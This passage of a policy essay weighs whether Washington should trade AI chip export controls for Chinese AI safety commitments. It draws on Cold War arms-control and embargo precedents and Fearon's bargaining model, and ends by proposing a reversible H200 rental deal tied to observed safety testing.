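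Smuggling makes even the total uncertain. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times more servers arriving from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Much of the gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made, so its figure includes Taiwanese servers that arrive through Malaysia or Indonesia. The figures also include ordinary servers, but they concluded from the average price that many of the servers contain AI chips.

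Whether an agreement limiting China's AI capabilities could be verified depends on what China promises, so McGuire goes too far in considering any such agreement impossible to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a named data centre contains a certain number of AI chips, or watch a developer test a model. A promise never to train a dangerous model anywhere in China would be far harder to check, but Washington would value it much more.

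### How a control differs from a missile

When the United States gave up its Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union faced fewer threats but did not gain a weapon. An export control works by withholding something, so lifting it gives the rival a new asset. If a deal is meant to restrain Chinese AI, offering AI chips in exchange works against that goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. McGuire notes that the two Cold War powers never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programs.

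Chip controls and weapons also differ in how easily their owner can undo a deal. Under the INF Treaty both sides destroyed their missiles, and replacing them would have taken years. Washington can reimpose a chip control overnight, but it cannot recall AI chips that Nvidia has already delivered. China would therefore worry that the US would cut off later deliveries, and the US would worry that China would break its promises once it had the chips. Delivering the chips in small batches would help with both problems, as taking turns does for Schelling's two donors.

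The domestic politics of AI chip controls are almost the reverse of those of weapons programs. Taxpayers pay for a missile program and contractors earn income from it, so the contractors lobby to keep it. An export control costs companies sales, so the industry wants it gone, and Nvidia lobbied to have the H20 restriction lifted. A chip control can still become entrenched, as the bills in Congress suggest, but its supporters are mainly people worried about security.

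Lastly, a missile works whether or not foreign companies cooperate, while a chip control has to be enforced every day in other countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent changes in US policy leave governments, including those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, unable to plan. If the United States offered to trade away controls that it had pressed these governments to adopt, they might be slower to help the next time.

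### Concessions that change the next negotiation

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon studied concessions that strengthen whoever receives them. He modelled two states that divide territory year after year. The more land a state holds this year, the better its chance of winning a war next year, so it can then demand more, and it has no way to promise that it won't.

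A state facing a demand compares fighting now with giving up the land and keeping the option to fight next year. If all the risk is in the second state's hands, it accepts when

(1 − p) / (1 − d) − c ≤ s + d × [(1 − q) / (1 − d) − c]

p is the first state's chance of winning a war now, and q is its chance after the concession. s is the second state's remaining share of the land, c is its cost of war, and d is how much it values next year relative to this year.

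Suppose that all the land is worth 1 a year, war reduces a state's payoff by 1, and d is 0.9. The second state holds half the land and has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 4 to it. If it gives up a hundredth of the land and its chance of winning falls to 49 per cent, accepting is also worth 4, so it is just willing to accept. But if that hundredth includes a mountain pass and its chance falls to 30 per cent, accepting is worth only 2.29, and it would rather fight.

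Fearon found that the two states can avoid war if they can divide the land finely and military strength changes smoothly with the land each holds. If each piece of land adds little strength, the concessions eventually stop at a stable division, but if each adds a lot, the stronger state may take nearly everything one piece at a time.

If Washington refuses a concession on AI chips, it usually keeps its controls rather than going to war, but the same logic applies. A few thousand H200s would change the balance only slightly, and Washington could stop after any delivery. Three million at once might be more like the mountain pass. Nobody knows how smoothly national power rises with computing power, which is a good reason to start small. China faces a similar problem, because accepting a limit on its AI development could leave it weaker in the next negotiation.

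### Refusing technology to the Soviet Union, 1978–1982

Cold War limits on technology sales are a closer precedent for AI chip controls than missiles are. In July 1978 President Carter cancelled the $6.8 million sale of an American computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, after Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents. TASS had wanted the computer for the 1980 Moscow Olympics, according to JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union*. Carter also required government licences for oil technology exports.

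Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* describes the argument inside the Carter administration over using trade as leverage against the Soviet Union. Brzezinski and others thought that the Soviets' looming energy shortage and dependence on American technology would let Washington win political concessions. Juanita Kreps, the commerce secretary, replied that trade could very rarely do this. American goods were a small part of Soviet imports, and Moscow could buy elsewhere. One official asked whether anyone really believed the Russians would free dissidents over a computer "that they could buy from the French".

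The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the case for leverage, under the heading of "economic diplomacy", in *Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, 1978). He argued that economic policy had to suit a new phase of the rivalry, in which the Soviet Union had reached strategic parity and the United States had reduced its role in the world. Technology was one area where the United States still had a clear lead. The idea was still respectable in Washington in 1981, when *Technology and Soviet Energy Availability*, a study for Congress, listed "linkage or leverage" among the options for exports of energy equipment.

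The largest attempt came after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies using American technology. The European governments were furious, and he lifted the ban that November, while martial law was still in force.

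*Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s* (Becker 1984), a RAND study for the Pentagon, explains why the pipeline sanctions failed. They hurt the Europeans more than the Soviet Union, offered Moscow few rewards for changing course, and were far too weak to make it loosen its hold on Poland. Becker thought leverage was most likely to work when a government used a large economic benefit or penalty to pursue a fairly minor political aim. Most Western attempts had used small benefits or penalties to pursue major aims.

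He also distinguished leverage from denial. Denial is meant to slow the rival's growth or military progress, so it works for as long as the restriction stays in place. A restriction used as leverage is meant to change the rival's behaviour, so the government has to be willing to lift it. US officials have described the AI chip controls in both ways. Offering to lift the controls makes denial less certain, and calling them vital to security makes them harder to use as leverage.

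Washington is in a stronger position now than in 1978 because China has no equivalent of the French computer industry to turn to. No other country sells AI chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. But exporters can still weaken the policy at home. After Carter embargoed grain sales over Afghanistan in 1980, Congress required compensation for farmers in any future embargo and protected exports due for delivery within nine months. Becker concluded that grain had lost its value as leverage.

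### For and against trading the controls

McGuire would never trade the controls. He wants to keep them out of talks on AI safety and to tighten them, which he thinks could widen the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then fear US AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on American AI. This is close to the Heritage Foundation's argument for using SDI as a lever instead of a bargaining chip. But a country that is far behind often refuses a freeze, as the Soviet Union did in 1967. McGuire also thinks nobody could verify an agreement today, and he relies on superior American AI to detect Chinese violations.

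Singer also rejects trading AI chips for safety commitments, but is more hopeful about talks. China has invested more in AI safety since 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to share methods and act in parallel, with neither making its restraint depend on the other's. They oppose giving China more powerful AI chips in return for limits on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

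This is a good objection to easing the controls in exchange for safety tests that Chinese companies would run anyway. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents without Washington easing the controls. But parallel action is less likely to produce inspections, or limits that put one side at a competitive disadvantage, so Washington might have to ease the controls to get those.

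Chatham House thinks the controls are a poor bargaining chip because they restrict only one ingredient of AI. Smugglers evade them, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and much of the benefit of AI comes from using it widely rather than from having the best model. Chatham House recommends coordinating with allies to add limits on who can train and run powerful models. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) goes further and calls the controls "a policy of the past" that only speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

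The case for a trade starts from a similar prediction. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington cannot hold back China's computing power indefinitely, and should cooperate with China because AI is likely to pose catastrophic risks to people everywhere. If the controls will eventually stop working anyway, it makes sense to trade them for concessions before then.

Most of these writers oppose a trade, but for nearly opposite reasons. If the controls matter as much as McGuire argues, China should be willing to make concessions to have them eased, but Washington should want more than China would give. If MacCarthy is right, Washington would lose little by lifting the controls, but China would offer little in return. The production figures support McGuire's view, and China's reluctance to buy the H200 supports MacCarthy's. A trade is most likely if Washington offers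 something that helps Chinese companies without making China dependent, in return for a commitment that requires little sacrifice from China but that it would not make on its own.

### A dated, reversible offer

Suppose Washington offered to let data centres in Malaysia and Singapore rent Chinese companies access to 100,000 H200s for a year from 1 March 2027. Under the November 2026 rule, the data centres need a licence to provide that much computing power. The licences would lapse every three months unless Washington renewed them. In return, China's largest AI developers would test each new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would let American experts watch the tests.

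Renting partly solves the recall problem, because the AI chips never enter China. Renting out 100,000 H200s would also provide a modest amount of computing power, equal to about 11 per cent of what Huawei will produce in 2026. This counts each H200 as one H100, because the two do arithmetic at about the same speed. China's government might accept renting more readily than imports, since Chinese companies already rent chips abroad and could keep buying from Huawei at home.

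Washington could end the rental, but it could not take back a model that a Chinese company had already trained on the chips. In three months, 100,000 H200s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming each performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time. That is around 15 times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Washington could limit how many H200s one customer may use at once, but the offer would then be worth less to China.

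The offer would fail if Chinese companies could get the same thing for less. According to Nanos and colleagues, they can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Washington would have to close that route before making the offer.

Checking the tests would be difficult too. A developer could show the Americans one model and hide a more dangerous one. The most revealing tests are also the ones neither government would want the other to see. Singer advises both sides not to share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data. American observers might therefore learn that a test had taken place but not whether it was any good.

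The two governments would also need to agree on which new controls would break the bargain during the year, and the offer should state which ones. If Washington blacklisted another Chinese company, China might stop the tests, just as it tightened its mineral controls after the Affiliates Rule. Some American officials would object even to this limit on new controls, and Congress could forbid the rentals.

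If China refused, Washington could leave the rule in place and would have lost only time. It would also have a better idea of what China is willing to concede. Washington never learned this about Moscow in the case of MIRV.
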